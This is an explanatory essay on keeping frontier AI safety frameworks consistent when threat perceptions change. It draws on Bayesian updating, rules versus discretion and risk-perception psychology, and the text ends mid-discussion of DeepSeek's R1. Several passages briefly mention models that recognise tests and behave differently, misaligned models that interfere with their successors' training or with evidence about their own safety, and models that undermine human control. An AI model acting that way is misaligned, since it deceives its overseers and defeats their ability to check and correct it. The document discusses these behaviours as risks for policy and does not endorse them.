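# Keeping AI Safety Policy Consistent When Threat Perceptions Change

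## What does it mean to change strategy when the situation has not changed?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. The research organisation METR counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

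Many of the measures in these documents are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. The first of these removed its pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are not ready. There were also several public alarms that year, including the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. A developer may change its approach because the danger has grown or shrunk, because it has learned something, or only because people have become more or less frightened. People disagree about whether fear, or the lack of it, is a good enough reason by itself.

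### Risk, evidence and perceived threat

Underlying risk is how likely and how severe a harm is, whatever anyone believes about it. Evidence is the information people have for judging that risk, such as test results and incident reports. Perceived threat is how likely and how severe decision-makers or the public believe the harm to be. Any of the three can change without the others, though ideally they would change together.

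A hypothetical lab has a chatbot that knows a good deal of biology. On Monday its staff finish a round of tests, and the model falls well short of the level at which the lab's policy requires tighter access limits. On Wednesday a newspaper reports that a man abroad used another company's chatbot to plan a poisoning. On Friday the board meets, and several directors want the model withdrawn. The model, its filters and its users are the same as on Monday, and nobody has rerun the tests. The news report adds a little evidence that people attempt this sort of thing, but the lab had already assumed they would when it wrote its policy. The main change since Monday is that the directors perceive a much greater threat.

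In other versions of the story, the underlying risk, the evidence and the perceived threat change in different combinations. Suppose that on Thursday an intruder copies the model's weights and nobody notices. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough computers can use them to run the model. The risk has gone up, but the evidence and the board's opinion have not changed. Or suppose a tester finds a better way of prompting the model, and it easily passes the threshold. It could have done the same on Monday, so the risk has not changed, but the lab now has evidence that it lacked. If nobody reads the tester's report, the perceived threat stays the same too. The changes are harder to separate if the newspaper prints the poisoner's method and the lab's staff find that it works on their own model. The article has then supplied real evidence, and it has probably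 also raised the risk, because other people can read it.

The situation that matters for strategy is the underlying risk together with the evidence about it, so it can change even when the model has not. Because nobody observes the underlying risk directly, the only question the board can ask on Friday is whether the evidence has changed.

It can be hard to tell whether the situation has changed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Models have also become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But its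 log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The evidence had become less clear, but that did not show that the model was either dangerous or safe.

### How a safety framework works

Many of the actions in a framework rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met. The condition is usually a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer must provide stronger protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the company's two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could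 open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards while it is still under development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

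Such a threshold measures capability, which is only one part of risk. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a capability to its possible effects in the world.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff test models with "early warning evaluations", giving each model extra tools and computing power to see what it could do inside a more elaborate system. They also set an alert threshold, meant to warn them if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

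The plan usually consists of safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, and others limit what users can get out of the model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious use or checking who the users are. Staff then assess the remaining risk. For a model at the critical level, they also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Google releases the model to outside users only after an internal governance body has accepted the remaining risk.

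Who decides varies by company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that receives briefings on risk and can call for outside review.

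Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting development in eight, and some provision for updating the policy in all twelve.

### Strategy and action

A strategy is the rule for choosing an action based on the evidence. New evidence may well lead to a different action under the same rule, so stronger safeguards are not, by themselves, a sign of a new strategy. A reversal is a change in the rule itself, even if the new rule only goes further in the direction of the old one.

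OpenAI provided an example of each within eleven days. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model in development. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the weights, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. OpenAI was applying a framework it had first published in December 2023 to new evidence, though from outside this may have looked like panic. It pointed out that it had gone through a similar exercise in June 2025, when its models were nearing the High threshold in biology.

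The text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to a model that reaches the Critical threshold, but OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out that its model had reached it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers had acted on the same sort of doubt in 2025 as a precaution. Treating "we cannot rule it out" as "yes" is an interpretation of the rule, though it seems to be a settled one by now.

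OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) lists further actions the company had taken. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI changed its strategy when it also announced that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework and would revise the framework accordingly. By late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold.

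However, OpenAI gave two reasons for the change: the Astra results and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both are evidence that the situation had changed, whatever one thinks of the new rule.

The board of the hypothetical lab has similar options on Friday. If the policy calls for new tests after any serious report of misuse, the board is following its strategy when it orders them. If the board withdraws a model that the policy would have left in service, it has reversed the strategy even if no one edits the document, because the lab isn't following a rule that the directors set aside whenever they are worried.

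Strategy and action are harder to tell apart when a framework contains a procedure for its own revision. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. Its staff may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if they judge that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Changes like these also follow from a rule, but a higher-level one that governs how the framework is revised.

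### The adversaries

Much of the danger that the frameworks address is adversarial risk, meaning risk from parties that act deliberately. Tests can show what a model is able to do, but not who will try to exploit its abilities or how hard they will try, so opinions about adversaries can shift more than opinions about abilities.

The most familiar adversaries are misusers, people who would use a model to cause harm. Their skills and resources vary widely. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns people with at most an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Hostile states are a harder problem. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that even users backed by a top-tier state would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Google sets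 a lower bar for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It acknowledges that state actors might want such a model, but recommends security designed for threats from insiders and well-resourced private groups, partly because anything stricter would slow innovation.

Rival developers are adversaries in a looser sense, since they need not wish anyone harm. The fear is that if a careful company stops, a careless one will carry on and set the pace for everybody. Anthropic had promised certain safeguards regardless of what other developers did, and it gave this fear as its reason for ending that promise.

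A misaligned model, one that pursues goals of its own, is the most unusual adversary because it is also the system being tested. Anthropic is concerned about models that AI companies use heavily in their own work, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Google has a separate capability level for models that are stealthy enough and aware enough of their surroundings that staff could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

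Developers do not agree on which of these to plan for. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered misalignment. A developer can also stop planning for an adversary. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that one of its security standards need not withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously it had exempted only those working for a state. It explained that the weapons misuse it feared was more likely to come through a jailbreak, a trick that gets users past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Anthropic cited no new evidence about insiders. It seems to have changed the standard because it reconsidered what it already knew, not because the situation or, on the face of it, its mood had changed.

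### The claim and the opposing claim

The claim examined here is that a developer should keep its strategy when the perceived threat has changed but neither the underlying risk nor the evidence has. The developer may change course as soon as the evidence calls for it, and a good strategy will specify in advance what that evidence would be. The claim applies to calm as well as alarm, so a developer should not loosen safeguards because of a quiet year or tighten them because of a bad headline. Its defenders can argue that abrupt reversals are disruptive and that people choose rules badly when they are frightened. They can also argue that if a developer's rules change with its mood, anyone who can frighten or reassure its board can steer it.

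The opposing view is that binding rules made in ignorance can do harm, and that a developer should revise them when they turn out to be wrong, without waiting for an external event to justify the change. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Some of Anthropic's early rules worked poorly. Its first policy required a full round of testing every three months, which took up staff time that could have gone into improving the tests. The policy also required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of autonomous ability, but the company later concluded that this level did not warrant them. By 2026 it had found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI),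 concludes that it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. On this view, alarm also deserves some respect, because a board may be right to worry about something its thresholds were never designed to catch.

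## When should a change in perceived threat change the strategy?

A frightened board may have noticed a danger that its thresholds miss, or it may only have read a bad headline. People who favour consistency think the board should change its strategy only if it has noticed something. Their argument has five premises:

1. The right strategy depends on the underlying risk and on the evidence about it.
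2. Perceived threat can change when neither the risk nor the evidence has changed.
3. People should change their beliefs about a risk only when they get new evidence.
4. A developer can work out in advance how to respond to the evidence it may get.
5. A developer that decides afresh each time will do worse than one that keeps to its rule, even if each decision looks sensible at the time.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, fear alone is not a reason to change a strategy. If premises 4 and 5 are also true, a developer can choose its rule beforehand and will gain by keeping to it.

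Premise 2 is the easiest to accept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). That spring, researchers put 25 artificial agents into a small simulated world, and the agents held a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw a picture of it, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he had not doubted it. He learned almost nothing from the picture, but it made an abstract possibility feel real.

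### Conservation of expected evidence

Premise 3 rests on a rule of probability that mathematicians call the law of total expectation. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 essay of that title. Today's belief must equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold later, with each weighted by how likely it is. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, this means:

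P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has turned up. If H is true, either E turns up or it doesn't, so P(H) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. The probability of each case is the probability of that outcome for E multiplied by the probability of H given that outcome.

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise our confidence in a belief, not seeing it must lower that confidence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, and they took a good life as proof too, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. A security team makes the same mistake if it takes an attack as proof of a determined enemy and a quiet year as proof that the enemy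 is waiting to attack.

Suppose a lab believes there is a 10% chance that a capable criminal group is trying to use its model for cyberattacks. If the group exists, there is a 90% chance of a serious incident within a year. If it doesn't, the chance is still 30%, because amateurs cause incidents too. Among 1,000 labs in this position, the numbers would on average be:

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
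|---|---|---|---|
| Threat is real | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Threat is not real | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |
| Share facing a real threat | 25% | 1.6% | 10% |

After an incident, the lab should raise its belief from 10% to 25%, because the threat is real for 90 of the 360 labs that have an incident. After a year without one, it should lower its belief to about 1.6%, because the threat is real for only 10 of the other 640 labs. The chance of an incident is 36%, and the average of the two updated beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 10%, the lab's starting belief.

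Suppose a second newspaper covers the same incident. The second article is about as likely to appear whether or not the criminal group exists, so the lab should stay at 25%. If the directors treat the article as a second incident, they will go to 50%, and a third article will take them to 75%. Two separate incidents could justify 50%, if neither made the other more likely. Before the board reacts to several reports, someone has to check how many incidents they describe. Any new details about the attackers in a later article would also count as evidence.

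### Writing the response beforehand

The same arithmetic supports premise 4. Suppose the lab's policy is to restrict access to the model once the probability of a real threat reaches 20%. The lab can calculate in advance that one serious incident would raise its estimate past this trigger and that a quiet year would not. It can therefore write down now that it will restrict access after one such incident, and it knows there is a 36% chance it will have to. If the incident happens, the lab takes a new action under an unchanged strategy. If the trigger were 30%, one incident would not be enough, and a board that restricted access anyway would have changed the strategy. The lab also needs a rule for when to relax the restrictions, and setting that rule is partly a statistical problem.

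Nobody knows that the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. If an incident were only twice as likely with the criminal group as without it, one incident would take the lab to about 18%, just short of the trigger. The staff should debate how much more likely the group makes an incident before one happens, when nobody knows which answer will suit them.

Carlsmith explains that the rule allows people to predict which direction a belief will move, though it is often misunderstood as ruling this out. The lab in the example should expect to become slightly less worried, because a quiet year is the more likely outcome. This is balanced by a smaller chance that its worry will rise by a larger amount.

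Worry can also be more likely to rise than to fall. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. The risk of death is then 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The person will probably see no sign, in which case the risk will rise to 10%. A lab whose models are approaching a dangerous ability may be in a similar position, and its staff should expect to grow somewhat more worried even if they think everything will probably turn out well.

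However, there is a limit to how much more worried they can expect to become. As Carlsmith explains, the chance that a belief will ever rise to x times its present level is at most 1 in x. A lab that puts the threat at 10% can have at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%. If it had a 60% chance of getting there, the average of its future estimates would be at least 12%, so its estimate should already be at least 12%.

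This limit can expose complacency as well as panic. If the directors say 10% but privately expect the next powerful model to push them well past 20%, either they are not worried enough now or they expect to overreact later. Carlsmith faced this problem after publishing a 5% estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. Together, these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such systems arrived. He realised that he would be far more worried than that, and concluded that 5% was too low. But he would not advise someone with a phobia of flying to raise their estimate of a crash just because they expect to be terrified on the plane. Telling the two cases apart takes judgement, and Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more.

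*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for overreaction that does not require knowing what the right beliefs were. Uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p), where p is the probability someone assigns to an event, so it is greatest at 50% and zero when the person is certain. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. If people update correctly, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. In the lab example, both come to about 0.013. A board whose estimate swings between 10% and 25% all year, and who ends no more certain than it began, is probably reacting to noise.

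Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast geopolitical events and found that the forecasters' beliefs had moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. This excess is fairly modest, although a board in the middle of a scandal may well do worse. Reacting less to everything would also be a mistake. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence but too little to strong evidence.

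### Time inconsistency

Premise 5 comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do worse by always making the best decision for the current situation than by following a rule. In one example, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once houses are there, though, its best decision is to protect them with dams and levees, and people build because they expect this. If they knew that the government would never build the dams, they would live somewhere else and not need them.

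This problem is called time inconsistency. A planner makes the best plan available, but no longer wants to follow it when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Patents have the same problem. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is most efficient, but a government that did so would get fewer new inventions.

The problem arises because people act early on what they expect the policymaker to do later. The best plan takes this effect into account. But by the time the plan is to be carried out, people have already acted, and a policymaker who decides afresh treats what they did as fixed. Following the plan and deciding afresh give the same answer only if expectations had no effect on what people did, or if the effect did not matter. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker need not be short-sighted, stupid or evil. The problem does not require a conflict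 of interests either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it can arise even if every household has the same tastes.

They use "consistent" to describe a policy of making the best decision at each moment. This can be confusing, because a developer that keeps its strategy even when another decision looks better is not "consistent" in this sense.

A hypothetical lab announces in January that it will delay its next model until certain safeguards are ready. In the spring, a rival decides whether to rush or to slow down and improve its own safeguards. It prefers to slow down only if it expects the lab to wait. In June the lab's model is ready but the safeguards are not. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for the lab, counting both its revenue and its concern for safety.

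| | Lab delays in June | Lab releases in June |
|---|---|---|
| Rival slowed down in spring | 8 | 10 |
| Rival rushed in spring | 1 | 4 |

By June the rival has already made its choice, and the lab does better by releasing its model whatever the rival chose. The rival can work this out in the spring, so it does not believe the lab's promise and rushes. The lab then releases its model and gets a payoff of 4. If the lab had been unable to break its promise, the rival would have slowed down and the lab would have got 8. The lab was tempted to break its promise in June even though it had learned nothing new since January.

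If the rival will rush no matter what the lab does, a lab that keeps its promise gets 1 and a lab that breaks it gets 4, so making the promise was a mistake. Premise 5 therefore holds only when somebody else acts on what they expect the developer to do.

Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's pause commitment is about whether the promise could have slowed other developers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, explaining that pausing alone no longer made sense when others were "blazing ahead." If the others would have done so regardless, Anthropic corrected a mistake. If some of them would have slowed down had they trusted the promise, Anthropic gave in to the same temptation as the lab in June.

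People other than rivals also act on a developer's promises. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now put no value on any lab's safety promises. A developer gains little from making a promise that nobody believes, even if it intends to keep it.

Expectations also matter when a lab tightens its rules. Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Similarly, a hospital will hesitate to build its systems on a model that the developer might withdraw after a bad headline.

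Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. The emergency exception is awkward for AI developers, because almost any alarm looks like an emergency to the people who feel it. Enforcing the rules is a separate problem, and a strict rule can also distort the evidence. If a lab must halt its main product when a model crosses a threshold, the staff who judge the tests have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

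### Learning when the world has not changed

One objection to the argument is that beliefs may rightly change while the world stays the same, as when a tester discovers an ability that a model already had. The argument allows for that case because, under premise 3, people can respond to new evidence.

A change of mind without new evidence is harder to deal with. Conservation of expected evidence describes an ideal thinker who has already drawn every conclusion from what they know, but real boards have not done this. Directors may reread last year's test results and realise they misunderstood them, or notice that two of their estimates contradict each other, as Carlsmith did with his 5% and 65%. Carlsmith says he is not asking people to stay loyal to their past views at the expense of being reasonable now, and someone who was wrong should just say "oops".

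Fear may even help people find such mistakes. Carlsmith suggests that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count while a soldier on the ground better understands what a casualty means. Directors who have only read about cyberattacks may have misjudged how bad one would be, and they could realize this after an attack on a company they know.

So premise 3 is too strong as it stands. People should change their beliefs about a risk when they get new evidence or find a mistake in how they used the old evidence. They should be able to say what the mistake was, and it should be one that would count as a mistake even if nobody were alarmed. For example, "We assumed that attackers would need a week, but our own tests show that they need an hour" meets this standard. "We didn't take it seriously enough" does not meet it until somebody explains what the board overlooked.

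### Contingencies that nobody listed

One objection to Premise 4 is that nobody can list every situation in advance, and developers seem to agree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks use discretionary language for pausing, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some also leave safeguards unspecified until dangerous abilities emerge. Both practices may be reasonable when nobody knows which measures will work, but they leave outsiders with little to check.

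But a rule need not list every situation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a commitment to add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. The developer does not have to predict who the novices will be or which weapon they will choose. *AI companies commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on commitments of this kind, because the response depends on warning signs that may or may not appear. A director who thinks a dangerous ability is decades away loses little by promising to act when tests reveal it.

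A regulator can also choose a fixed rule without knowing how the technology will turn out. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a regulator who must divide computing power among research, safety work and customers before learning how productive the safety work will be. For each possible level of productivity, the regulator compares the result of a fixed division with the result of the best division someone could choose if they knew that level in advance. The difference is the regret, and the regulator chooses the division whose largest possible regret is smallest.

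A lab could choose between strict and light access limits in the same way. Suppose the strict limits are 3 units worse than the light ones if the danger proves small, and the light limits are 10 units worse than the strict ones if it proves large. The strict limits have the smaller worst-case regret, 3 rather than 10, so the lab chooses them without having to estimate how likely either case is.

But the method works only for cases the lab can identify in advance, so the objection succeeds for dangers that nobody has imagined. A developer can't decide the full response to a surprise beforehand, though it can decide who will handle it, how quickly they must act and what precautions apply in the meantime. Premise 4 is therefore only partly true for AI, where the surprises may be large, and a framework should leave room for judgement.

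### Politics and rivals

Premise 1 seems to leave out politics and the behaviour of other developers. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025), Anton Leicht argues that political changes had made the safety movement's 2023 strategy obsolete. In 2023, politicians knew they understood little about AI and welcomed briefings from experts, who could also warn them about the risks. Leicht credits these briefings with helping bring about the British government's AI Safety Institute and the first international summit on AI safety. By 2025, many politicians believed they understood AI, and their aides could easily find out which side an expert had taken in earlier political fights. American politicians had also come to associate AI safety with the Democrats, although the Democrats gave it little priority.

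Other countries' governments had changed their language too. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" did not appear in a statement on AI by the Group of Seven, a club of large, rich democracies.

Leicht compares the movement to Intel, which was losing market share in memory chips in 1985 and switched to processors. The comparison is good because Intel's market really had changed. A politician's opinion of AI risk is a perception of threat, but for someone trying to pass a law it is also a fact about the world. Advocates who ignored it would be planning for the political conditions of 2023. Other people's perceptions can therefore be part of a developer's situation, and a change in them can justify a new strategy for dealing with those people.

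That is not by itself a reason for the developer to change its safeguards. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons works just as well after an election as before it. Leicht is writing about how to influence policy, not about how dangerous a model must be before its developer restricts it. He also warns that AI could go well right up until it goes very badly, without a series of smaller accidents to alert politicians in time. In that case, a developer that matched its safeguards to how worried politicians were would have the weakest ones just before it needed them.

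Rivals affect safeguards more directly. If another company has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, a lab may prevent very little harm by restricting its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown might be needed, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Premise 1 should therefore be that the right strategy depends on the risk, the evidence and what the developer's actions would achieve. Rivals' behaviour affects all three. But a lab can see years ahead that it will have competitors, so it can decide beforehand how to respond. It can also promise to take a burdensome measure on condition that the other labs take it too, as *AI companies commitments* recommends.

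### A test for a justified change

With these corrections, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one it began with. A developer should keep its strategy unless it has new evidence, has found a mistake, or faces different circumstances that alter what its actions would achieve. It can ask three questions before changing the strategy:

1. What do we know now that we did not know or had misunderstood when we chose the rule, and would the opposite news have moved us the other way?
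2. Does the existing rule already tell us what to do about it?
3. If someone had described this situation when we chose the rule, would we have written the new rule instead?

The directors who wanted to withdraw their chatbot after a newspaper story can say little in answer to the first question, because their policy already assumed that people would attempt such crimes. The lab with the 20% trigger has learned something from its incident, but its rule already covers the case, so it should restrict access and keep its strategy.

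The lab that promised in January to wait, and wants to release its model in June, has learned nothing new. If it had been asked in January whether it wanted an exception for when waiting became hard, it would have said no, because the promise was meant for that situation. If the lab instead discovers that its rival never intended to slow down, it has learned something new that the promise did not cover, and it might well have made the promise conditional if it had known.

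Anthropic's decision in 2025 to relax its security standard on insiders is a harder case. The company cited no new evidence, but it explained what it now thought was wrong with the old rule. If that reasoning is correct, it was also correct when Anthropic wrote the standard, and the change passes. Someone who doubts the reasoning can dispute how many employees could steal a model, or how likely theft is, without guessing whether the company had become less afraid.

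## Why do perceived threats move more than the threats themselves?

The directors who wanted to withdraw their chatbot had read about one poisoning, and the poisoner had used another company's product. People often react this strongly to a single case, and psychologists have studied why since the 1970s.

### Examples that come easily to mind

*Availability* (1973), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment in which people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When 99 of the listeners judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

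The listeners seem to have judged how common something was by how easily they could remember examples of it. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember. It goes wrong when examples are memorable for another reason, such as heavy news coverage. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how often 41 causes of death killed Americans. Participants thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. For *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), Combs and Slovic went through two newspapers and found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, although diseases killed about 100 times as many people as homicide did.

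Dread and unfamiliarity also affect how risky something seems. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic compared how several groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings roughly followed the number of deaths. Slovic did not dismiss the public's view as simply wrong. People learn little from one train crash about the next, but a small accident with a new technology may mean that nobody understands it well. People can therefore be right to take a minor AI incident more seriously than the damage alone would suggest.

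### Fear that ignores the odds

For *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked separate groups of people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss. These were the median answers:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A short, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid losing money was roughly proportional to the probability of the loss. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount they would pay to avoid it by less than half. The payments were hypothetical, but the difference between the two rows is hard to explain unless fear made people disregard the odds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect" in a 2002 paper.

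If a lab's filters cut the risk of an engineered pandemic to a tenth of what it was, a director who is picturing the pandemic may still be about as frightened as before, and may see little point in the filters. A disaster that large can justify expensive precautions even when it is very unlikely, but the board still has to consider how likely it is, or it cannot tell which safeguards are useful.

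### Alarm that spreads

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a whole society can become alarmed. A few people say they are worried about a danger. Others who know little about it take this as evidence that it is real, and some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to look callous. The more people talk about the danger, the more easily examples come to mind, so more people worry and talk. Activists, journalists and companies can start this process on purpose.

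One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television programme warned that Alar could give children cancer. Apple sales fell, and the manufacturer took Alar off the market within months. The Environmental Protection Agency thought that a breakdown product of Alar probably caused cancer, but its estimate of the risk was far lower than the campaigners'.

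Cascades can form without fear or social pressure. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt chose one of two urns at random. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held two marked "b" and one marked "a". Each participant in turn drew a ball in private, put it back and announced which urn they thought had been chosen. Participants heard the earlier guesses but never saw the other people's balls. They earned money for a correct guess.

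Suppose the first two people both draw "a" and say A. The odds on urn A are now 4 to 1. If the third person draws "b", the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so that person should still say A, and so should everyone after them, whatever they draw. Six people may all say A on the evidence of two balls. If the urn is really B, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two people both draw "a" and lead everyone else to the wrong answer. Anderson and Holt saw cascades in 41 of the 56 rounds in which one could have formed.

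A board that hears five other labs are alarmed is in the same position as the later participants, so it should try to find out what each lab has actually seen.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American politicians and journalists were soon warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Meanwhile, the American intelligence agencies kept revising their secret National Intelligence Estimates:

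| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500, in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | 50–200, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Number later found | About 4 |

The estimates fell by a factor of at least 20 in three years, while the Soviet ICBM force grew from nothing to about four missiles at a single base. Most of the fall was a proper response to evidence. American spy planes had found no ICBMs in service, but they had photographed only part of the country, so missiles could have been elsewhere. Satellites began returning film in August 1960, and within about a year they had covered most of the likely sites.

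The high starting point is harder to defend. The analysts did not know how many missiles the Soviet leaders intended to build, so they estimated how many the country could build. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting about his production lines. But the first Soviet ICBM was slow to fuel and awkward to deploy, and Moscow chose to wait for a better one. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it learns what a model would let an attacker do and assumes that many attackers are about to do it.

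Interests also affected the estimates. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the estimate of 200, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the one of 50. All three services had access to much the same evidence. By then the official figures were less than half those of 1958, but they were secret, so voters that autumn still worried about the old gap.

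### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 came close to the best public American models. DeepSeek had built it on V3, a model from the previous month, and said V3's training run cost about $6 million. A week after R1's release, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17% in one day. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* called the mood "hysteria".

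Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek-V3 cost roughly what anyone following the field should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before V3, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. V3 was somewhat weaker, which Amodei counted as another factor of two, so a model that cost about an eighth as much would be on trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 was about five to eight times cheaper, which is on the trend or a little short of it.

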